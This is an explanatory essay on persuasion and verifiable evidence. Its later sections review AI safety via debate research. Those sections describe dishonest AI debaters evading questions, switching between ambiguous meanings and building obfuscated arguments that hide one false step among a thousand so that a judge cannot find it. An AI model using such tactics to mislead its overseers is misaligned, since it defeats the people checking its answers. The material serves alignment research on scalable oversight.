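Genuine reports don't help a buyer who can't read them. If he can't tell grade 1 from grade 5, every seller can hand him a report. A dental patient looking at an X-ray is often in this position. Some judges can verify part of what they hear and must decide how to use that limited ability. In the experiments in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2020), for example, the judge could verify one of a speaker's two claims.

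Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's facts. The salesman shows him the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that none of the others is better than the worst he has seen. The buyer no longer learns everything, but he isn't fooled. He also has to know how many facts the salesman could have shown, and the investor listening to a promoter may not know that.

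The buyer may not even know whether the seller has any evidence. Suppose only some sellers have a mechanic's report, and that having one is unrelated to the car's quality. A seller with a bad report can now pretend to have none:

| Share of sellers with a report | Grades that sellers hide | Price a silent seller gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | At most grade 1, which buyers can infer | £1,000 |
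| 90% | Grade 1 | £1,714 |
| 50% | Grades 1 and 2 | £2,571 |

In the last row, a seller with grade 1 gets £1,571 more than his car is worth. Honest sellers without a report pay for part of this. Their cars are worth £3,000 on average but sell for less, because buyers rightly suspect that some silent sellers are hiding something and can't tell which ones.

### Speakers who admit some weaknesses

A financial adviser usually knows many things about an investment, and his client doesn't know how many. Dziuda (2006), in *Strategic Argumentation*, models an expert who knows arguments for each of two options. He can show or hide any of them but can't invent one, and he can't prove that he has shown them all. He is either honest and reveals everything, or a "persuader" who always wants the judge to choose the same option.

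A persuader admits some arguments against his own option in order to look honest. An honest expert is very unlikely to know arguments for only one side, so a completely one-sided report would reveal that he is a persuader. Dziuda mentions an advertisement for the database program dBase IV, which disclosed that the program cost more than its competitors and was worse at handling errors.

If the judge knows which option a persuader would favour, she should count only the arguments for that option, unless the report is very balanced. Both kinds of expert reveal all of those arguments, so she knows she has seen them all. She cannot infer from the number of unfavourable arguments how many more the expert has hidden. An adviser who volunteers a few drawbacks therefore gives his client no extra reason to trust him, although the client probably feels that he does.

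If the judge doesn't know which option a persuader would favour, a short report is worthless to her, since it could come from someone hiding arguments for either option. A report with many arguments for one option is more useful, because only an honest expert or a persuader for that option would make it.

Dziuda also finds that a persuader hides more when the judge expects him to be honest. A judge who suspects persuasion may do better with an expert who knows less. If she has a good idea of how many arguments such an expert would have found, she can better estimate how many he is hiding.

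### Convicting 60% when 30% are guilty

A speaker who can't hide or forge anything may still be able to choose what to find out. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the best-known example. A judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty. She thinks convicting an innocent person is just as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts if the chance of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. He chooses how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but must report the result truthfully.

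With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With a perfect one, she convicts the guilty 30%. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, but also does so for three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, the results are:

| | Points to guilt | Points to innocence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guilty (30) | 30 | 0 |
| Innocent (70) | 30 | 40 |

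When the investigation points to guilt, the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 3/7, or 7/3. This raises the judge's odds of guilt from 3/7 to 1, a probability of 50%, and she convicts. The prosecutor tells no lies and the judge reasons correctly, yet she convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, knowing that only 30 are guilty and that he designed the investigation to get convictions.

The judge also gains nothing from the investigation. If she had acquitted everyone, she would have been right about 70 defendants. With the investigation, she is right about 30 of the people she convicts and all 40 she acquits, which is also 70. The prosecutor has given her just enough information to change her decision without making her right more often. A dentist could do something similar by buying a scanner that never misses decay but also flags many healthy teeth.

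A stricter judge would convict fewer innocent defendants. If she convicted only when guilt was at least 90% likely, the prosecutor's best investigation could implicate only about three of the 70 innocent defendants, and she would convict about 33% of all defendants. The prosecutor also has to know what share of defendants are guilty. Suppose he designed his investigation for a 30% share and a judge who convicts at 50%. If the share were actually 25%, the investigation would raise the judge's belief in guilt to only 44%, and she would acquit everyone. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies this problem for a prosecutor who knows only how often the court convicts.

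Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor commits himself to the investigation and to reporting what it finds. If he could misreport it, he would always say it pointed to guilt, and the judge would ignore him and acquit everyone. Most speakers aren't bound this tightly, but some come close. US prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the defendant, and medical researchers have to register clinical trials in advance if they want to publish in major journals. The judge could still learn from the prosecutor if he were allowed to withhold the result, as long as he couldn't forge it and she knew which investigation he had chosen. She would then treat silence as a sign that the result hurt his case.

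Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other form of communication would get the prosecutor a conviction rate above 60%. This limit partly protects a rational judge, but only if she knows how common guilt is and how often the investigation implicates innocent people. A dental patient, for example, rarely knows how often the dentist's scanner flags a healthy tooth.

### Speakers with opposite interests

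If one speaker leaves facts out, an opponent may supply them. The promoter described earlier showed an investor only the eight favourable facts out of twenty, which left the investor 96% confident in an unsound company. If a rival who wants the investor to stay away shows him the other twelve, his confidence falls to 16%. The investor doesn't have to be suspicious of either speaker or know how many facts there were, because each speaker has supplied what the other left out.

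Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, investigated when competition among speakers brings out all the relevant facts. They found that a sophisticated judge who knows what evidence is relevant and what each party wants may not need competition, because she can treat a single speaker's silence as evidence against that speaker's case. Competition is not generally enough for a judge who lacks this knowledge, since the speakers may all prefer to hide the same thing. It can be enough if their interests are sufficiently opposed.

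Suppose the speakers want the judge to move in opposite directions, and she is about to reach a conclusion that the full facts don't support. Correcting her would help one of them. If that speaker has all the evidence, he can present it and change her mind, so the wrong conclusion can't last. This holds whichever direction she is wrong in.

Opposed interests help the judge only when the speakers can produce evidence that the judge can verify and understand. Without it, the speaker who is right can only assert his claim, and his opponent can just as easily deny it. If one dentist gains from a filling and another gains from preventing it, and the patient can't read the X-ray, the first will say "decay" and the second "no decay" whatever it shows, so the patient learns nothing new about his tooth. Opposed interests also don't help if only one side has the evidence, because the other side has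 nothing to produce.

A judge with no evidence can still get the truth from two speakers if their interests aren't completely opposed. Wolitzky describes a judge who acts on what the speakers tell her if they agree, and otherwise takes an action they both dislike. For example, a homeowner could cancel a building project whenever her architect and builder disagree about what it needs. If each expects the other to be honest, neither gains by lying. But she must be able to believe that cancelling is sensible when they disagree, and the scheme fails if the two can agree on a lie beforehand. It can't work with exactly opposed speakers, because whatever hurts one of them helps the other.

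Competition can even make speakers less honest. In the experiment described in *Trust me* (2022), sellers with low-quality products tended to lie more when they competed with each other. Buyers did not allow for this, and their beliefs and purchases were much the same as without competition. They also behaved as if they could rely on what sellers told them, although there was an equilibrium in which the messages would have been uninformative. The models in this section assume a judge who understands the speaker's incentives, so they may overstate how well real judges protect themselves.

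### When lying is expensive

Jiang treats cheap talk and verifiable evidence as opposite extremes. In cheap talk there is no penalty for lying, while a speaker who can't forge evidence is like one who faces an infinite penalty for lying. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* deals with the cases between them, in which a speaker can lie but faces some penalty. The penalty might be guilt, the effort of making up a story, or the risk of a fine or a lost reputation.

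A simple example shows how such costs separate honest speakers from liars. Suppose half of all used cars are good and worth £5,000, and half are bad and worth £1,000. Sellers know which they have and have no reports to show. Buyers pay what they expect a car to be worth after hearing the seller describe it. Anyone who calls a bad car good suffers a cost, which buyers know:

| Cost of the lie | Owners of bad cars who lie | Likelihood ratio of "it's good" | Price of a car described as good |
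| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| £1,000 | All | 1 | £3,000 |
| £3,000 | One in three | 3 | £4,000 |
| £5,000 | None | No false claims | £5,000 |

In the first row, the owner of a bad car gets £3,000 minus the £1,000 cost if he lies, and only £1,000 if he admits the truth. All of these owners lie, so buyers learn nothing. In the middle row, some owners must lie, because if none did, a car described as good would sell for £5,000 and lying would pay. As more of them lie, the price falls until it reaches £4,000, where a liar keeps £1,000 after the cost, the same as he would get by being honest. In the last row, no one lies, because lying costs £5,000 and a car described as good can't sell for more than that.

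The liars in the first row still pay the cost, so a cost that is too low makes them worse off without helping buyers. The expense of making a claim adds to its credibility only if it is greater for someone whose claim is false. If every seller had to pay £500 to advertise, owners of good and bad cars would both find it worthwhile. Sanchirico, in *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, models legal evidence as having a cost that depends on what the person did. Someone who paid a bill can easily find the receipt, while someone who didn't would have to forge one. He argues that evidence that is impossible to falsify is unlikely to be the best choice for a legal system, even when it's available.

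Even a very small disincentive to lie can matter when the speaker and judge share some interests. Wolitzky describes work by Chen, Kartik and Sobel on problems like the biased manager's. If larger values lead to larger reports and investments, a tiny disincentive to lie can help rule out equilibria in which the judge learns less than she could, including babbling.

Guilt probably doesn't reliably keep speakers honest, though. In *Trust me*, low-quality sellers lied more under competition even if they were strongly averse to lying and to guilt. A fine or a lost reputation may deter people better, but usually only if someone can find out that they lied.

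### When the buyer never finds out

That condition often fails in markets for credence goods, such as dental treatment and repairs, because customers may never learn what they needed. If a computer repair shop replaces a working part along with a broken one, the computer works and the customer has no reason to complain. The shop therefore risks little by recommending unnecessary repairs, and the customer's reluctance to pay may be the main thing that restrains it.

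Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter tested what happens when that reluctance weakens, in *Insurance coverage of customers induces dishonesty of sellers in markets for credence goods* (2016). They had computers repaired at shops that didn't know they were in an experiment. The average bill was about €70, but it rose by more than 80%, to over €125, when the shop learned that an insurer would reimburse the customer. Most of the difference came from unnecessary parts and overcharged working time. In a survey, repair shops mainly attributed such higher bills to insured customers caring less about keeping costs down.

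Insurance changed how much the shops could gain by exaggerating, without giving them new information about the computers or making customers worse at checking the work. Technicians may have replaced some doubtful parts out of honest caution, thinking the customer wouldn't mind, but caution is a less likely explanation for charging for hours that nobody worked.

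## Does an opponent expose a false argument?

A customer who can't check a repair bill could pay a second technician to look for mistakes in it. This doesn't help if the two technicians only contradict each other. But they might narrow their disagreement to a question the customer can settle himself, such as whether a new part is in the computer.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems on this principle so that people could judge answers too complicated for them to check directly. In the simplest version, two AI systems see a question and each gives an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge then decides which system gave the most useful true information. A win for one is a loss for the other. A system that plays repeatedly against copies of itself should learn whatever strategy wins.

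The proposal depends on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, a system that learns to win should end up telling the truth. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold for some questions and judges but not others. Neither speaker has to lie in their game, since both can choose the same answer.

### Why one flaw is enough

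Suppose Alice and Bob are trying to convince a judge where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. A speaker who changes the subject concedes the last point, so neither compares the beaches or brings up Hawaii.

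All the possible points, replies and replies to replies form a huge tree, and fully justifying the right answer may require the entire tree. A debate follows only one path through it. That path can still be good evidence about the rest, because at each fork an opponent looks for the weakest branch. If the opponent reaches the end without finding a flaw, there probably isn't one. Similarly, an amateur at Go can get a good idea of which of two professionals is better by watching one game, without understanding most of the moves.

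Counting prime numbers shows more exactly how an opponent can expose a false claim. Suppose Alice claims there are 50,847,535 primes below a billion, one more than the true number. She must also say how many are in the lower and upper halves of the range, and the two figures must add up to her total. Because the total is wrong, at least one of the figures is wrong, and Bob points to one that is. Alice then has to split that half in the same way. After 30 rounds, one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Before that, the judge only has to check Alice's addition. If all of Alice's figures had been true, she would have won whichever halves Bob picked.

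Bob therefore needs to find only one mistake, however many other things Alice said. In competitive debating, by contrast, debaters lose marks for leaving any argument unanswered. Irving and colleagues worry that their rule may seem unnatural to judges. If Alice makes one moving point and one weaker one, and Bob shows that the weaker one was misleading, the judge may still believe her because of the moving one.

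The rule also needs adjusting when an argument combines several pieces of weak evidence, because the argument can survive losing one. Irving and colleagues suggest that speakers could state their confidence in each piece, and an opponent could attack a piece only if the speaker had overstated that confidence.

### How much a weak judge could gain

Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, gives a way to measure what a judge gains from a debate. Suppose the judge can do only polynomial-time calculations, whose length grows fairly slowly with the size of the question, for instance with its square or cube. On his own, he can answer only questions that such a calculation settles.

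A judge can settle more questions if a speaker gives him a proof. Finding a route that visits 500 towns in under 10,000 miles may be very hard, but anyone can check a proposed route by adding up the distances. NP is the class of questions for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that the judge can check quickly.

Now let Bob reply to Alice. She deserves to win if:

there is a statement x such that, for every reply y, H(q, x, y) = 1

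Here q is the question, x is what Alice says, y is what Bob says, and H is 1 if the judge then sides with Alice. Each further move adds another "there is" or "for every". Irving and colleagues show that if the number of moves can grow with the size of the question, perfect play gives the right answer to any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a limited amount of memory, however long it takes. These problems include counting primes and working out who would win a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns. Computer scientists generally believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

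This result assumes that the speakers have unlimited computing power. To expose Alice's false count, Bob must know at every stage which half she got wrong. A computer can count the primes below a billion, but none could count those below a 600-digit number, so Bob would have to guess in that case. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They also want the speakers to be evenly matched, since a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob can't refute. Using two copies of the same system makes them evenly matched.

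*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* points out that the judge in these debates has to accept a speaker's claims about enormous calculations unless the other speaker disputes them, which means assuming that at least one speaker is honest. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues defend this assumption in *Writeup*. They argue that if honesty beats every lie when the judge reasons this way, speakers who play to win will be honest, so it doesn't matter what the judge would have concluded if both had lied.

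A more serious problem is that a judge may believe a false objection to a true claim. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* considers the possibility that every claim, true or false, has an objection that sounds decisive at first. Bob could then appear to refute Alice whether or not she was lying. So true objections to lies must not only exist but also be easier to find, or more convincing, than false objections to the truth. The experiments in which false arguments changed people's views about as much as true ones are discouraging. But those people were judging whole arguments, and a debate is supposed to leave the judge with a claim small enough to check.

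### When speakers can only show facts

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) analyses a simpler kind of debate, in which the right answer depends on a list of facts and each speaker can reveal a fixed number of them. Neither speaker lies about the facts, because the judge could check and punish a lie. The judge then works out the most likely answer from the facts revealed.

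If each speaker can reveal as many facts as the answer depends on, the honest speaker wins, because he can show everything relevant without his opponent's help. If the answer depends on even one more fact than each speaker can reveal, the judge can end up as wrong as possible.

Suppose a bridge is safe only if all eleven of its welds are perfect, and perfect welds are extremely rare. This bridge is safe, but each speaker can show the judge only ten things. The honest speaker shows ten perfect welds, and his opponent shows ten photographs of the paintwork. The judge still thinks the eleventh weld is almost certainly flawed, so he decides that the bridge is unsafe.

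The buyers who treated a used-car seller's silence as bad news would have asked why the opponent left out the eleventh weld, but this judge doesn't. Kovařík and Carey deliberately assume a judge who ignores how speakers select their facts, so their bad cases result partly from his naivety.

An opponent can also waste an honest speaker's turns by revealing facts that look alarming until someone explains them. Each explanation may take several turns, so with enough of these facts, the debate ends before the honest speaker gets to the main point.

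The true side does better when each fact is independent evidence for one side or the other. Both speakers then present their strongest facts, and the judge's error depends on the difference between what each had to leave out. For example, suppose eight facts about an unsound company look favourable and twelve look unfavourable. If its promoter and a rival can present eight facts each, the two sides cancel out, and the investor's confidence that the company is sound stays at 50%. If they can present ten each, the promoter runs out of favourable facts and the investor's confidence falls to 31%. With twelve each, it falls to 16%, the level that all the facts together justify.

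Kovařík and Carey also suggest testing a debate by swapping the order in which the speakers argue. If the outcome changes a lot, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth.

Speakers in this model can't make high-level claims like the one that kept the debate about primes short by covering half a billion numbers in one sentence. Kovařík and Carey think such claims are probably critical for debates to work. But a speaker can be wrong, vague or dishonest about them in ways that aren't possible with a claim about a single weld.

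### Evasive and ambiguous speakers

Barnes and colleagues tested debates between people at OpenAI, an AI company, in the second half of 2019. They settled on short but confusing problems from the book *Thinking Physics*, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. Two people who understood the answer argued in front of a judge who didn't, and one debater had to defend a wrong answer.

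At first the speakers could write more or less what they liked, and even clever judges who spent about an hour on a debate didn't reliably choose the right answer. The dishonest speakers were good at avoiding the weak parts of their arguments. In one debate, the honest speaker asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly. The dishonest speaker pretended not to understand the question, then asked one of his own.

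The researchers responded with stricter rules. Each speaker makes a few short claims, the other objects to some of them, and the next round covers only one objection. The judge awards the debate to whoever wins the last and narrowest round. Later rules also let a speaker dispute whether an opponent's claims support the answer, which addresses claims that are true but misleading.

In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes explained that the judge can't be the one to choose which objection to pursue, because the judge would only be guessing. The speakers often know where the mistake is, so either of them can choose, but they must give up a small part of their score each time. An honest speaker who is heading for a real mistake will win this back, unlike a dishonest one who keeps searching a sound argument.

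Ambiguous arguments were harder to expose. In a debate about an iceberg with air trapped inside, one speaker argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but it doesn't follow that any water spills. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill, but there is no increase. The speaker could switch between the two meanings depending on which step his opponent attacked. With only 250 characters for each argument, an honest speaker found it difficult to explain the trick to the judge.

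Barnes and colleagues answered this with cross-examination. Researchers can save a copy of an AI system when it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask the copy what it meant by "the iceberg", and the copy doesn't know which step is under attack. If it consistently gives one meaning, the opponent attacks the step that fails on that meaning. If several copies give different answers, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction. The police officer who asked a suspect to describe his evening before mentioning the footage used a similar method. In debates between people, a teammate who has read only the earlier part of the debate can stand in for the copy.

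This seemed to help in the examples the researchers tried. But it works only if the honest speaker knows which step fails.

### Mistakes that neither speaker can find

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reported a problem that their debate rules couldn't fix. A dishonest speaker can often give a long argument for a false conclusion in which only a few steps are wrong and neither speaker knows which ones. They called this an obfuscated argument. The honest speaker knows that the conclusion is false, so he knows the argument contains a mistake, but he can't show the judge where it is.

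One example is a debate between two speakers about whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, is prime. The number is the product of two large primes that are extremely hard to find. The honest speaker applies a test showing that it isn't prime and gives a proof that the test works. The proof consists of a lemma and an argument that the test is reliable if the lemma is true.

The dishonest speaker says that RSA-2048 is prime. In a slightly tidied version of his argument, he picks a number X and makes two claims. No prime up to X divides RSA-2048, and no prime between X and its square root does either. (If a number isn't prime, it always has a prime factor no bigger than its square root.)

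The honest speaker knows that one of these claims is false, but not which. If he could tell, he could make his opponent split the range in the false claim repeatedly, and find the factor after about a thousand splits. Since he can't, he can only say that one of his opponent's steps is wrong and that he doesn't know which. The dishonest speaker can say the same about the lemma and the argument that depends on it.

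Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular argument would fool a careful judge. The honest speaker could explain that checking his proof is far easier than finding the factors of RSA-2048. The failure to find a mistake in the proof is then much stronger evidence than the failure to find a factor.

It is harder to tell the two sides apart in physics. One problem that Barnes and colleagues describe asks which of two pipes will squirt water further. Barnes, who was playing both speakers, was confident that without friction they would squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue for the wrong answer:

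1. By Bernoulli's principle, the pressure in a fluid is lower where it flows faster.
2. This means that the pressure is higher in one pipe than in the other.
3. Higher pressure makes water squirt further, so that pipe squirts further.

Barnes was fairly sure that this was wrong, but she couldn't find the flaw. As the honest speaker, she could only say that one of the steps must contain a mistake. A dishonest speaker could have replied that the argument about perpetual motion must contain a mistake, and that argument also has steps that a layperson can't assess, such as how a difference between the pipes would power a machine.

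The judge might prefer the perpetual motion argument because it is simpler. Barnes and colleagues didn't want to depend on this preference, because the judge would again be comparing the overall strength of two arguments he doesn't understand. Debate was supposed to avoid that by giving him one small claim to decide.

### How to hide one false step among a thousand

These arguments follow a general recipe. Suppose a dentist wants to fill a tooth that doesn't need it, and neither she nor her honest rival knows how deep the decay goes. She argues that the decay has passed through the enamel, and that if it has, the tooth needs a filling. Exactly one of these steps is false, the first if the decay is still within the enamel and the second if it has gone through. The rival knows that the conclusion is wrong but can't say which step is false.

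The dentist can then support each step with two more. To defend any claim P, a speaker picks another claim Q that is about 50% likely to be true, and argues for:

- if Q, then P
- if "if Q, then P" is true, then P

If P is true, both of these are true. If P is false, exactly one of them is false, and Q determines which. (An "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false.) The number of steps doubles each round, so after ten rounds the argument has 1,024 steps, and only one is false.

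Suppose for simplicity that there are 1,000 steps. The judge starts at 50%, and the argument either is sound or contains exactly one false step. He checks some of the steps at random and finds nothing wrong:

| Steps checked | Chance of finding the false step if there is one | Judge's belief that the argument is sound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 2% | 50.5% |
| 100 | 10% | 52.6% |
| 500 | 50% | 66.7% |
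| 950 | 95% | 95.2% |

A sound argument always passes 20 checks, and an unsound one passes them 98% of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/0.98, or about 1.02, so passing is almost no evidence that the argument is sound. The judge has to check nearly the whole argument to become 95% confident.

An opponent who knows where the false step is can lead the judge to it in ten choices, each time picking the half of the remaining argument that contains it. If he guesses each time, he will reach it in about one debate in a thousand. A debate can therefore replace hundreds of checks with one, but only if the opponent knows where the false step is.

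The judge's last decision also becomes very difficult. An honest speaker who knows only that one step in 1,000 is false has to call each step 99.9% likely to be true, while his opponent says 100%. Barnes and Christiano saw this in their physics debates. In an unfinished argument for a right answer, already about 30 claims long, the largest disagreement about any final claim was between roughly 100% and 96%. The judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest speaker.

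The debate rules reward speakers for giving accurate probabilities, so that an overconfident speaker loses more on average than they gain. But when only one step in 1,000 is false, an overconfident speaker is penalized only in the rare debate that lands on that step.

### Would a good opponent have found the mistake?

An honest speaker could reply that his opponent has had every chance and every reason to find a mistake in his argument, so if the opponent still can't point to one, there probably isn't one. This is often good reasoning, and it is why people trust a proof when many mathematicians have looked for a mistake in it and found none.

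The more likely the opponent was to find a mistake if there was one, the more his failure to find one should raise the judge's belief that the argument is sound. If he would have found a mistake 95% of the time, that belief should rise from 50% to 95%. If he would have found it only 2% of the time, the belief should rise to 50.5%, as it did after 20 random checks.

A judge who doesn't know the subject can't tell which of these cases he is in. Suppose he thinks the mistake is easy to find in half of all false arguments and difficult to find in the other half. An opponent would then miss the mistake in 51.5% of false arguments, so if the opponent finds none, the judge should be 66% confident that the argument is true. That is too high if the speaker is a deceiver, who will choose an argument whose mistake is difficult to find. An honest speaker therefore also has to convince the judge that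 a mistake in an argument like his would be easy to find.

Barnes and Christiano give three reasons why an honest debater may fail to convince the judge that a mistake in his argument could be found if there were one. The claim may be false, since some sound arguments are so long that nobody could expect to find a mistake in them. It may be true without the debater knowing it. Or he may know it from experience that he can't put into words. For example, a physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may feel that one approach will be tidy and another will get messy, but that feeling means little to someone who has never solved any.

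One reader of Barnes and Christiano suggested a second debate about whether the dishonest speaker's argument looks obfuscated. Barnes and Christiano agreed that this was the obvious next step, but thought it might fail because the reasons for suspicion are often unspoken. Barnes told Filan that in mechanics she might find an argument suspicious because it avoided simpler reasoning about energy, but in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like.

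A judge can't identify an obfuscated argument by its length, because honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. The judge also can't reject an argument because it differs from the speaker's real reasons for believing the conclusion. Experts take intuitive shortcuts, and to persuade a layperson they often have to build a longer argument that they never used themselves.

It's unclear how common this problem is. Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying, but they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the mistakes. Barnes told Filan that the team had mostly written some arguments and looked them over, and hadn't firmly established the result by experiment. The logical recipe proves that such arguments exist, but not that a speaker can always make one sound natural or find enough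 claims about which the opponent is unsure.

### What limited speakers can establish

Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the honest speaker has limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only what that speaker has the resources to verify. They express this with another complexity class, MA, named after Merlin and Arthur. Merlin, who can work out anything, gives Arthur a proof of manageable length. Arthur can do only fairly quick calculations, but he may toss coins to decide what to check. A claim belongs to MA if, when it is true, some proof would very probably convince Arthur and, when it is false, no proof would be likely to. NP is defined the same way, except that Arthur cannot toss coins.

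If the speakers, like Arthur, can do only fairly quick calculations, their debates reach only MA, not PSPACE. In practice, their arguments must be short enough to write out in full. Each speaker can then read the other's argument, quote any unsupported step and demand a defence of it. Barnes and Christiano accept that this works, but they point out that if there is enough computing power to check that many steps, the speakers could simply write out their proofs and let a machine that imitates a human checker go through them.

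Debate could still be useful within this limit. A machine can check far more steps than a person can read, so the judge may be able to rely on an argument he could never have followed alone. But he cannot expect to rely on arguments that are too long even for the machines.

This rules out a lot of what experts know. Barnes and Christiano think that experts can be justifiably 90% confident of many more things than they could prove to a layperson in a reasonable time. A dentist may recognise decay in an X-ray because she has seen thousands of others. In principle, she could state how often she was right in her first thousand cases and in her second thousand, and invite a rival to challenge either figure. But she probably doesn't remember the cases, and the rival never saw them. Barnes told Filan that the same difficulty applies to AI systems, which may learn a useful rule of thumb from an enormous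 amount of data without recording how well it worked on each part.

Barnes and Christiano thought researchers could either look for ways to trust what a system has learned from data without asking it to argue for each conclusion, or look for a restricted class of long arguments in which speakers can reliably find the mistakes. Later debate protocols try to do the second.

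## Which long arguments can be tested by checking a few steps?

If an argument is a formal proof, with steps a computer could check, a judge can expose a false one without anyone telling him where the mistake is. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) summarises the 1990s result that makes this possible, the PCP ("probabilistically checkable proof") theorem. A speaker can rewrite a proof so that a judge who reads only three randomly chosen bits of it, each a 0 or a 1, has a fixed chance of rejecting any supposed proof of a false claim, however long the proof is. If that chance were one in ten, thirty independent attempts would miss a false proof only about 4% of the time.

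The rewriting spreads any mistake over the whole proof. Suppose an honest proof contains the numbers 3 and 5, and a dishonest speaker changes the 5 to a 6. The speaker must then treat the two numbers as the first points on a straight line and write down the next 998. The honest line goes 3, 5, 7, 9 and the dishonest one goes 3, 6, 9, 12. Two different straight lines can cross only once, so these match at the first point and differ at the other 999. The real construction is much more complicated, partly because the judge has no correct copy to compare with, but it relies on the same idea.

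### Why human judgement is different

Most arguments include steps that only a person can settle, such as whether a clause in a contract is fair. A judge can ask an expert about clause 3 and clause 4, but there is no clause 3½ to ask about, and the expert's answers don't follow a formula that anyone could use to extend them, as the line does. Computer scientists model the expert's judgement as a black box, which gives answers but doesn't show how it produces them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the PCP theorem is false for arguments that consult a black box.

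*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no method with a single speaker can work for all such arguments. If the expert's answers follow no pattern and the conclusion depends on every one, a speaker can hide a single false answer among the rest, so the judge again has to check nearly all of them.

Checking a few steps works much better when some wrong answers would not change the conclusion. Suppose an argument consults the expert 1,000 times, and its conclusion would hold even if 100 of the reported answers were wrong. To reach a false conclusion, the speaker must misreport more than 100 answers, so thirty random checks would miss every lie at most about 4% of the time. Chen and colleagues build a full protocol on this idea, in which the speaker also proves formally that the reported answers lead to the conclusion. They think this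 robustness is a natural requirement when the answers come from people, who make mistakes anyway. They suggest that rephrasing questions, or asking several people and taking the majority answer, could help provide it.

Asking more people doesn't help, though, if a single wrong step makes the whole argument fail. A contract, for example, may be safe only if every clause is. Five lawyers can judge a clause more reliably than one lawyer can, but one bad clause still makes the contract unsafe.

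### An opponent who reads every step

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use contracts as their main example and mention companies and governments that lost millions because of misplaced commas. Their solution, doubly-efficient debate, brings back the second speaker. Alice writes out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that one. For a contract with 2,000 clauses, a lawyer might read only one.

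An honest speaker can always win the basic version of this debate with only slightly more work than it takes to carry out the argument, even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

An obfuscated argument doesn't work here, because Bob can go through Alice's steps one at a time until he finds the false one. To argue that RSA-2048 is prime, for example, Alice would have to write out every division, and she would never finish. But the requirement to write out every step also excludes true claims whose full justification is too long. In addition, both speakers have to predict accurately what a person would say about each step.

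People often disagree about a step, so in another version Alice gives probabilities. Suppose she is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and says there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in a particular study. If Bob objects, the judge asks human raters, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

Small errors can add up in this version. Suppose a conclusion holds only if 1,000 independent steps are all right, and each has a 99.9% chance of being right. The chance that they all are is only 37%. If Alice calls every step certain, she makes the conclusion look certain too, but she exaggerates each step by only a tenth of a percentage point, which Bob could hardly prove by asking people.

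Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore limit how strongly the conclusion can react to the steps. If a change of one percentage point in the steps' probabilities can move the conclusion by up to K points, the number of human judgements grows with K². (Even when K is 1, the constants in the written protocol call for millions of judgements of the disputed step. The theorem is about how the cost grows, and isn't a practical estimate of it.)

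The judge may need to read very little of a long argument if the speakers can do the rest of the work. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the debate query complexity of a problem as the smallest number of bits a judge must read to decide a debate about it correctly. Suppose Alice writes down the results of a million simple logical operations, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads 20 bits to find out which operation Bob means, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. The judge then reads three more bits, the operation's two inputs and its result, and checks whether the result is correct for those inputs.

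For every problem that debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the input's size. For an input of a million bits, the judge reads around 20. If the answer depends on the whole input, no debate can make this number much smaller, even if the judge chooses at random what to read.

This result assumes that the speakers have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which operation is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the speakers have limited computing power or the steps need human judgement. Finding the mistake therefore seems to be a bigger obstacle than the judge's reading time.

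### Making a hidden flaw worthless

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that Bob no longer has to find it. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into a few subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely they are to be true. Alice then chooses a subclaim for which she thinks his probability is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim in turn. In the last round, a person judges the claim they have reached, and Alice receives:

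reward = direction × (truth − Bob's probability)

The direction is +1 if she said his probability was too low and −1 if she said it was too high. The truth is 1 if the person judges the claim true and 0 otherwise. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

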